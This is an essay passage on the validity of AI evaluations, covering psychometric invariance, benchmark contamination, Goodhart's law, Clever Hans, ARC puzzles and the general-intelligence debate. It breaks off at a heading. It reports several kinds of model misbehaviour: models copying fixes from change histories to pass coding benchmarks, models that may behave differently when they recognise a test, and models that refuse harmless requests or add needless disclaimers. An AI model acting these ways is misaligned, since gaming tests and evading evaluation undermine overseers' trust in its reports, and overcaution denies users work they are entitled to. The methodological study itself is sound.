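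Measurement invariance is the general condition for such comparisons. It means that test takers with the same ability have the same likely scores, whichever group they belong to. William Meredith, an American psychologist, defined it in 1993 as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F gives the probability of each range of scores X, y is a level of the ability ξ, and g is a group of test takers. For the examiner with the bridge question, this would mean that both of her figures for people, 0.8 and 0.02, also held for the machine.

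Since nobody can observe ξ, psychologists have to check the condition indirectly. One method, differential item functioning analysis, compares people from two groups who have the same overall ability and looks for individual questions on which one group still does better. It works only if the researcher can match the groups on ability first. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has difficulty meeting this requirement for translated benchmarks, because a model's overall performance changes with the language. According to the paper, there is no known systematic study of whether language-model benchmarks keep their meaning in translation, although psychologists have made such checks on their own questionnaires for years.

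Another method estimates the loadings in each group and compares them. Sühr and colleagues did this with a statement from a personality questionnaire, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. They gave GPT-4 the same questionnaire a hundred times and got a loading of 0.25. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which here is 36 per cent for people and about 6 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4's answers were almost as strongly connected with neuroticism, at 0.24, and no trait reached the 0.3 that psychologists usually require.

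Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody can use this statement to measure a language model's personality, either because it means something different to the model or because models don't have open-mindedness as a trait. The comparison is rather uneven, though, because the human figure comes from differences between 470 people, while the model's comes from differences between one model's repeated answers. Those answers vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, its open-mindedness would not vary between runs, and we would learn little from the loading. The team acknowledges that treating a single model as a population is disputable. They also report that earlier experiments, in which the model played many different characters, showed no measurement invariance either.

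The problem can also arise when comparing two machines. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on law can therefore raise a model's average score more than the same training on chemistry, but Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to think that the extra legal training makes a model more intelligent in general. They still regard leaderboards as useful for ranking models on a set of tasks.

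### Questionnaires that did not predict behaviour

A more direct way to check whether a test works on machines is to see whether it predicts what they do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes might show. The models wrote references for male and female candidates, recommended neighbourhoods to black and white people moving house, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

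The questionnaires seemed to work at first, but their scores didn't predict behaviour. Models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, much as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. But for both sexism and racism, the correlation between scores and behaviour was negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low score for sexism but filled its references for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can harm their chances of being hired. One likely reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers the caution that developers have trained into a model, while a request for a reference does not.

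Perhaps the fault lay in the questionnaires, which psychologists wrote about human attitudes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new questions about things language models are known to do, such as adding needless disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. Their answers formed five stable traits and passed the usual checks of consistency. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

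On average, models' descriptions of themselves had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of them. Poor human judgement doesn't explain this, because people's ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with those given by other language models. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, meaning how readily a model refused or urged caution. People judged this trait more reliably than any other, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own descriptions. Only wordiness showed some agreement, with a correlation of 0.40, and with 25 models that could be chance. So the human content of the older questionnaires can't fully explain the mismatch.

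In both studies, models described themselves or gave opinions. A mathematics exam makes the model do mathematics, so its result is much closer to the behaviour that people want to predict. But the studies' warning about one common kind of evidence also applies to tests of ability. Contreras's questions gave consistent results, and the correlation between sexism and racism scores agreed with theory, but neither result showed that the scores meant what they seemed to mean.

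### Failures that would not trip a person

An unfamiliar machine can also fail a test of an ability it has. In the invented example, a failure lowers the estimated chance that a person has the ability from 20 to about 5 per cent, because people with the ability fail only one time in five. Suppose a machine with the ability fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to bridges, and a machine without it fails 90 per cent of the time. A failure then lowers the estimate only from 20 to 12 per cent.

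In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis gives several reasons why a pass means less when the machine is new. He and a colleague once left a blank space at the end of a line when they tested GPT-3, an early language model. No human reader would have noticed the space, but it made GPT-3 get wrong a question it would otherwise have got right. The models that Jung and colleagues tested were similarly sensitive to the order of the answer options. When the team reversed a scale that ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which hardly affects people, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

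Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. Examiners know the usual reasons why a person's performance falls short, such as nerves, illness or bad handwriting, and can allow for them. But no one expected that a stray space in the input could lower a machine's performance.

Davis's example of the board game Go shows that a real inability can mislead too. Players normally use a board of 19 by 19 lines. A beginner given a 20 by 20 board would probably play the whole game without noticing. The champion programs of the time could not play on it at all, because their designers had built them for exactly the 361 points of the normal board. If a person couldn't make one sensible move on the larger board, an observer would conclude that he couldn't play Go. That conclusion would be badly wrong for the program,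 which could beat nearly everybody on the normal board.

Davis explains that people who write tests for people leave out questions that every candidate could answer, and order the rest by how hard people find them. He suggests that a program of his day might correctly say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a school science exam, but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded. Language models are much better now, and current ones should be able to answer the watermelon question. But the order of difficulty still comes from people, so a tester who sees a machine fail an easy question can't infer that it will fail the hard ones.

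### What a weakened pass leaves open

A pass that proves little is not evidence that the ability is missing. At the bottom of the examiner's range, where machines pass just as often without the ability as with it, her estimate stays at 20 per cent. To lower it, she would need evidence against the ability, such as failures that the test's format could not explain. Sühr and colleagues similarly concede that nobody can prove that language models lack a personality. They say researchers can only check whether the theory behind a human test explains the models' answers as well as it explains people's.

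The uncertainty is also only about whether a machine that does the task has the broader ability. A correct explanation of a collapse is still correct, and a proof that Lean accepts is still a proof, whether or not the machine has that ability.

People can learn the figure that the examiner lacks as they did for students, by watching what the machines that pass can do afterwards. Deciding which machines should count as the same kind is harder. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 language models, many of which are variants of a few originals, and some of which do only one job, such as writing code. There is no agreed way to draw a fair sample from such a collection. Developers also replace their models within months, so a figure measured on GPT-4o may be wrong for its successors, whereas an examiner can expect next year's students to be much like this year's.

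## How test scores mislead and which controls correct them

An examiner may not know how often a machine would pass a test without the ability being tested, but she can try to block the ways it might do so. In the bridge example, if she cut that rate from 0.45 to 0.1, a pass would raise her estimate of the probability that the machine can reason to 67 per cent instead of 31. A control is an experiment that removes one possible explanation of a result and leaves the rest unchanged.

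### Clever Hans

In 1904 many German scientists believed that a horse named Hans could think. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to do sums, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. He also answered correctly when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, which made a hoax unlikely. A board examined him that year and concluded that his abilities were genuine, as Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

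The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, explains how he found out what the horse was doing. He first discovered that Hans answered just as well when nobody asked the question, aloud or silently. The horse therefore had to be getting his information later, while he tapped. To find out whether he was getting it by sight, Pfungst fitted him with blinders and had the questioner stand either where Hans could see him or out of view. Hans fought to get a look at the questioner, so in some tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. The table shows how often he was right:

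| | Questioner hidden | Unclear | Questioner visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blinders | 24% of 25 tests | 72% of 39 | 82% of 44 |
| Large blinders | 6% of 35 tests | 18% of 11 | 89% of 56 |

Hans wore the large blinders in both conditions, so discomfort can't explain why he failed in only one of them. The results with the small blinders show how easily a weak control can mislead. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see. By that count, Hans was right 53 per cent of the time without seeing anyone, and several observers concluded that he needed no visual signs.

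Pfungst then watched the questioners. After asking a question they bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number they jerked their heads up, too slightly for people who didn't know about the movement to notice, and Hans stopped. Sceptics suggested that the questioners moved because the horse had stopped, so one observer timed the head and another the hoof with stopwatches. On average the hoof followed the head by about half a second. The order was clear for two questioners, one of them Pfungst himself, but much less so for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Controlling the movements deliberately gave better evidence. Anyone who knew the signals could make Hans tap any number they liked, and Hans failed when the questioner suppressed the movements.

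According to Mitchell, Hans also failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. He was skilled at reading tiny movements that people didn't know they were making, but he wasn't doing arithmetic. Testing him on more sums would not have revealed this as long as someone who knew the answers stood in front of him.

### Questions the model has already seen

A language model's training data may contain a test's questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people publish benchmarks, post solutions and discuss them.

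Developers can search their training data for the test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, but as Mitchell points out, a search for matching text misses reworded questions. Outsiders seldom have access to the data, but they can compare scores on older and newer questions. Critics found that GPT-4 did much better on coding problems published before its training data ended in 2021 than on later ones. Even if the later problems were harder, that would be unlikely to explain a sharp drop at exactly that date.

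A third method is to see whether the model can recite the answers. OpenAI used this method on its own programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which it published in August 2024 and which soon became a standard measure of progress. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a reported fault that a programmer fixed. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes a set of tests that it can't see.

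OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

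Faulty tasks lower the score of an honest solver, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the report didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

About 82 of the audited tasks were faulty, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If those are all impossible without inside knowledge and the rest are sound, a model that had never seen the fixes could score at most 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little to gain from better programming. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

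To test how far the problem had spread, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details that the conversation hadn't supplied. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of a change, details that would be very hard to guess. The example from GPT-5.2 is weaker. It reproduced a fix that skips a database query when the username or password is missing, but the prompt had already mentioned the missing username, and a good programmer might have thought of the rest. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

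Testers can control for contamination by asking questions that the model can't have seen, because they were written after its training or kept private. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, that models scored significantly lower when researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark.

Rewording old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Suppose the question is how many pencils Anna has left if she buys 4 boxes of 6 and gives 5 pencils away. A program can replace the name and the numbers with blanks, so that the answer becomes xy − z, and then fill the blanks in thousands of ways. With 7 boxes of 8 pencils and 9 given away, the answer is 47 instead of 19. A pupil who understands the first version should be able to solve the second, but memorising 19 doesn't help. The benchmark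 GSM-Symbolic applied this method to school mathematics, and *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports that small changes were enough to cause errors. The models tested were from 2024, and systems that now prove open conjectures are unlikely to fail on such simple questions, but the method is just as useful for harder ones.

Fresh questions may happen to be harder than the old ones. To check, a tester can give both sets to people who have seen neither. If people do equally well on both but the model does worse on the fresh set, difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

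### When developers aim at the test

A test can lose its value even if none of its questions leak. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a teacher wants to know how many of 5,000 French words her pupils have learned. She tests them on 50 of the words, chosen at random. A pupil who knows 3,000 of the words should get about 30 right. The next year she uses the same 50 words, and the pupils have found out what they are. The same pupil learns the 20 he was missing in an evening and gets full marks, but his vocabulary has grown only from 3,000 words to 3,020. His score predicted his vocabulary only while he had no reason to treat those 50 words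 differently from the rest.

Developers can inflate a model's score on a popular benchmark without knowing any of the questions. They try many training techniques and keep the ones that raise the score. Bean and colleagues explain that, after years of this, the techniques that remain suit that benchmark in particular.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, stopped being a useful test within months. Its tasks are longer but come from similar sources. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

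If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 of those 80 points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. Models may have passed others by copying solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories. Models did become much better at programming in this period, but the score can't separate that improvement from the effects of lenient tests and copying.

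Testers can keep a benchmark useful for longer if they hold some questions secret and regularly replace the public ones. They can also check whether a gain on the popular benchmark comes with gains on tests that nobody was trying to score well on.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A shortcut gets the right answer without using the ability being tested. Unlike a memorised answer, it can work on questions the system has never seen. Mitchell describes a program that identified malignant skin tumours in photographs partly by detecting a ruler, which pictures of harmless growths tended not to include. Another system matched people on a reasoning benchmark in which answers containing the word "not" were more often correct. New questions from the same source would have had the same flaw. The control is to remove the link between the cue and the correct answer, for example by photographing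 harmless growths next to a ruler.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used this approach on analogies between strings of letters. If `abc` changes to `abd`, what should `pqrs` change to? Most people say `pqrt`, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023, other researchers had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. But the ordinary alphabet is very common in a model's training data, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences.

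Lewis and Mitchell therefore invented new alphabets, some with a few letters reordered and others that used symbols such as % and &. Suppose m and s trade places, so that part of the alphabet runs `p q r m t`. If `abc` changes to `abd`, then `pqrm` should change to `pqrt`. Someone who falls back on the usual order would say `pqrn`.

People did about as well with the invented alphabets as with the real one, so the new problems were not simply harder for everyone. The GPT models did substantially worse with the invented alphabets. But a model might fail because it loses its place in an unfamiliar alphabet, even if it understands the analogy. A tester could check this by asking it only which letter comes after m in that alphabet. The models were GPT-3 and some of its successors, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

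### Puzzles that call for a new rule

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design a test that would be hard to pass from memory. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience, and published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and what "inside" means.

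A puzzle consists of grids of coloured squares. Language models usually receive them as text, with a number for each colour. Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 4 4 7 4 4 | 7 |
| Example 2 | 1 3 8 | 3 |
| Test | 2 2 6 2 2 | ? |

The rule is to keep only the middle square, so the answer is 6. A typical real puzzle shows several rectangles on a larger grid, and the solver has to copy the contents of the largest one.

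In 2024 a contest offered $600,000 for a program that could solve about 85 per cent of a secret set of puzzles, and the best entry solved about 54 per cent. Soon afterwards an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on another set that Chollet had kept from the public, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 a puzzle. Chollet and his colleagues have since released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which has interactive ones. GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so that test also has almost no room left for improvement.

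Keeping the puzzles secret prevents solvers from memorising the answers. But a solver can still find a rule that fits the examples and isn't the one the designer intended.

### Asking for the rule

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by asking models to state the rule as well as the answer. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different".

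The solution to one puzzle, as in the invented one above, was to keep the middle square. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule: find the colours that occur least often, sort their code numbers and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In the invented puzzle this rule also gives 7, 3 and 6. But for the input `9 2 5`, the correct answer is 2 and Claude's rule gives 5. The code numbers are arbitrary labels, and a person looking at coloured squares would never see them.

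The team sorted the rules into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit. This table covers only puzzles with a correct answer:

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
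| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The human figure rises to 91.1 per cent without the rules that the team couldn't classify. This is the usual way of reporting the result, and it assumes that people who wrote something unclear understood the puzzle about as well as the others. If none of them did, people would be no better than o3. Even so, the team identified an unintended or wrong rule behind only 7 per cent of people's correct answers, against 27 per cent of o3's.

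A stated rule is useful evidence only if the model was following it. In more than 90 per cent of the cases the team examined, the answer matched the stated rule, whether or not the answer was correct. That is encouraging, though a model could also work out an answer first and then find a rule to match. The team also gave the models 48 of the puzzles three times, and the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs for only a little over half of them.

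People and models did not take quite the same test, because the people saw pictures and the models mostly read numbers. People given numbers might also have used numerical shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. The comparison also depends on how one counts. On their first attempt people solved 73 per cent of the puzzles, slightly fewer than o3's 77 per cent. But *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives the human accuracy in the original ConceptARC study as 91 per cent, which would put people well ahead.

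When the models received pictures, a tester who counted only correct grids would have underestimated their grasp of the concepts, rather than overestimating it as in the other format. With programming tools, o3 produced the right grid for only 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini produced 6 per cent of the grids and 24 per cent of the rules. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could understand a puzzle and still draw the wrong answer.

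The team did not examine the rules of newer models, but it did try a simple control on GPT-5.2, replacing each digit with a symbol, such as ? for 1 and & for 2. The puzzles stayed the same in every other way. The table gives the scores from two runs:

| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

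Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC puzzles tied the model's skill to the usual digits. Another possibility is that the model reads rows of punctuation less reliably than rows of numbers. Either way, a score of about 80 per cent overstates how well it would do on the same puzzles in another notation.

### One rule, five uses

Someone who has grasped a rule can do more with it than solve the next example. The benchmark PotARCin tests this in newer models, and extends the method that Mancoridis and her colleagues used to find potemkin understanding. For each ARC puzzle, the model has to use the rule in five ways:

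- write a program that carries it out;
- judge which of five new examples follow it;
- invent an example of its own;
- repair a faulty example;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but succeeded at all five other tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles written by the researchers, the figure was 1 to 8 per cent.

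Some of this drop follows from arithmetic, since a model that succeeds at each task 80 per cent of the time would succeed at all five only 33 per cent of the time if its failures were independent. The models did better than independent failures would imply, because a puzzle that was easy in one form tended to be easy in the others.

Beger and colleagues made a more revealing comparison within the same puzzle. They took cases in which a model had written a correct program for the rule but made a mistake on another task, and ran the program to see whether it gave the same wrong answer. On the public puzzles, it did so only 21 per cent of the time. So the models had usually stated the right rule and then failed to follow it, rather than applying a mistaken rule consistently.

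People do this too, but without a proper human baseline we don't know how often. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, but they didn't measure how many people could do all five tasks, one of which requires writing a program in Python. They also ran most of the models at low effort to save money. The scores of 1 to 8 per cent therefore can't show that the models understand less than people.

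The extra tasks changed the ranking of the models. Kimi K2.5 solved 63 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way, compared with 73 per cent for MiniMax M2.5, but it succeeded at all five tasks 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for MiniMax. Ranking the two by the ordinary score alone would therefore put the model with the weaker grasp of the rules ahead.

### What response times can show

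Asking for a rule relies on the test taker's own account, but psychologists have also learned about mental processes from measurements that don't. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes and asked whether the two objects were the same shape. In the matching pairs, one object was a rotated copy of the other. People were nearly always right, so their accuracy revealed almost nothing about how they compared the shapes.

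Their response times were much more informative. People took about one second when the two objects had the same orientation, and the time rose linearly with the angle between them, to more than four seconds at 180 degrees. We would expect this if they mentally rotated one object at a steady 50 to 60 degrees a second until it lined up with the other. If they had compared lists of features, such as the number of cubes in each arm, the angle should have made little difference.

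Shepard and Metzler rotated some objects like a picture turned on a wall, and others in depth, so that different sides came into view. Rotation in depth changes the flat drawing far more, but response times rose with the angle at about the same rate for both. People therefore seemed to be turning a three-dimensional object in their minds rather than the drawing. Psychologists argued for years about this, because other processes could also produce a straight-line increase, but the experiment ruled out many explanations that accuracy scores would not have.

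Timing is less informative for a language model, which does roughly the same amount of computing for each word or part of a word. Its mistakes can be more useful. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. A system that simply carried out the task should do equally well whether the answer was likely or unlikely text, so the pattern comes from GPT-4's training to predict text.

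### Mitchell's six principles

In her 2025 talk, Mitchell drew on research with animals and babies to propose six principles for testing machines:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in whatever you are testing.
2. Doubt your own explanation as well as other people's, and design controls for the alternatives.
3. Vary the questions to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Ask how the system gets its answers.
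5. Separate performance from competence, since a system may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability.
6. Study the failures, and publish results that don't support your hypothesis.

Her main example of the second principle is a dispute about babies. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet show in which a circle with eyes tried to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

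In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. When they moved the bounce to the bottom of the hill, the babies tended to choose the square, and when the circle bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. One of the original researchers replied that changes to the puppets might have hidden what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger repeat of the experiment, run in 37 laboratories, found no significant preference for the helper.

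Mitchell thinks AI research has too few such exchanges, partly because conferences treat repeating an experiment as unoriginal. The exchanges can also be too slow, since the argument about the puppets took 17 years and developers replace language models within months.

### How benchmark designers support their claims

Bean and his colleagues examined how often benchmark designers take such precautions. They selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, out of 46,114 from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and had 29 experts review them. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only about a third compared the models with people. Most defined the ability they set out to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

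Just 16 per cent used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing results. This omission matters a great deal for small benchmarks. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 4 percentage points. Another model that gets 84 right may be no better, because a 4-point gap could easily arise by chance.

The review makes eight recommendations:

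- define the ability precisely;
- keep other abilities out of the test;
- choose a representative sample of questions;
- explain the limits of any reused material;
- prepare for contamination;
- use statistics to compare models;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

A test's questions can easily be unrepresentative without anyone noticing. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on these questions is a poor guide to how it would perform with awkward numbers.

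When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But errors of judgement are very unlikely to have reduced a true majority to 16 per cent. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference.

### Tests on paid work

Many of these difficulties arise because the tester wants to infer an ability. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine can do certain jobs can test it on those jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges decide whether the machine's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

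The best system managed this on 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

The index still needs some of the same controls. Developers can optimize for it, as they can for any benchmark, and it covers only the kinds of work in its sample. Unlike many jobs, a freelance project also comes with written instructions and ends in a finished product that someone can judge. But these limits concern which work the result extends to, and a tester can check that by trying more work.

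Realistic tasks also help because a model may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeating a test doesn't solve this, since every run contains the same signs that it is a test. The paper proposes presenting the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like everyday use, and comparing the model's behaviour. Pfungst made a similar comparison when he had the questioner step in and out of the horse's view.

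## Whether behaviour alone is enough

Pfungst needed only to observe Clever Hans's behaviour under the right conditions to work out how the horse answered questions. Some researchers think that evidence of this kind is also enough to show that a machine is intelligent, while others think it never can be.

### Turing's reply to Jefferson

In a lecture on 9 June 1949, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", the British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Konigsberg points out that Jefferson was asking for more than consciousness. Jefferson believed understanding grows out of a history of sensing and feeling, so a machine without such a history could only imitate it.

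Turing replied the following year that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, we could not be sure that other people think. To avoid arguing about this for ever, he wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing then imagined a machine that could defend its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep giving answers this good, Jefferson would not call it an easy contrivance.

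Turing's argument is strong because it relies only on consistency. Anyone who accepts behaviour as evidence of thought in people needs a reason to reject it in machines. Konigsberg and Maudlin both give one, which is that we know much more about other people than their behaviour. This makes a machine's good answer weaker evidence than a person's, but it is still evidence, and a large and varied body of behaviour might make up for what we don't know about the machine.

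### The case that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues made this case for language models in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Johnson explains in a University of California article about their work, they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person could achieve, and a system doesn't have to work like a human mind or surpass people.

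They sort the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What a system has to do |
|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Read and write at a basic level, and hold an adequate conversation |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

In February they judged that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They did not think general intelligence required the third, which very few people reach. By November, AI systems had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which comes close to the third tier, at least in mathematics.

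One argument for relying on behaviour is that no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. This is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. A leaked exam paper could explain one high mark, and a chess engine could explain a high chess rating, but neither would explain success at chess, law, poetry and mathematics together, as a general ability would. Breadth is less useful against a rival explanation that is just as broad, such as training on an enormous amount of human writing about all of these subjects. To weaken that explanation, a tester needs problems that the writing doesn't already solve.

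The definition also leaves unclear whether general intelligence is the ability to do the tasks or whatever lies behind that ability. In the first case, a system that does the tasks has general intelligence, and nobody needs to infer anything further. In the second, the tasks are only evidence of it. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates the question of what intelligence is from the question of how we could tell that something has it. Someone can rely on behaviour to detect intelligence without believing that intelligence is behaviour, just as a doctor can use a thermometer to detect an infection without believing that an infection is a high temperature.

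### Their answers to objections

Chen and colleagues often answer an objection by describing someone who lacks the supposedly essential feature but is plainly intelligent. They answer the objection that language models have no body by pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. They answer the objection that models don't set their own goals by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered every question accurately, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked. They acknowledge that models need far more examples than children do, but reply that a chess player who took ten years to become a master plays as well as one who took a year. They also acknowledge that models make things up, but note that people confidently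 assert false memories.

Philosophers who commented on the article at Daily Nous thought some of these replies were too quick. Will Conner objected that Hawking did have a body and set his own goals. He added that people usually require a body because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it biased to include the human ability to control movement in that definition.

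The reply about the chess master works only if intelligence is a level of skill. If intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, as Chollet proposed when he designed his puzzles, then the player who needed ten years is less intelligent in that respect. The reply about false memories is better, but another commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say where her answers are likely to be weak. A tester can find out whether a machine can do this by asking how confident it is in each answer and checking whether it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence.

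People disagree partly because they treat human-level intelligence as one thing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the article, calls it "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so a machine may have it in one sense but not in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and worse than people in others. Whether such a system can do "almost all" human tasks depends on how one counts them.

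In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. He argues that we can explain a language model's behaviour without intelligence, because we know that it works by predicting text, but that we have no such explanation of human behaviour. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro (2026) replies to arguments of this kind that brains, described at the same low level, only pass on electrical and chemical signals, yet nobody concludes that they can't reason.

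Gilestro has the stronger argument. We can know that developers trained a model to predict text without knowing how it predicts the next line of a correct proof, and one way to do so might be to work out the proof. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's explanation would be sufficient only if it also accounted for which problems a model can and can't solve.

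### Benchmarks, pigeons and news sources

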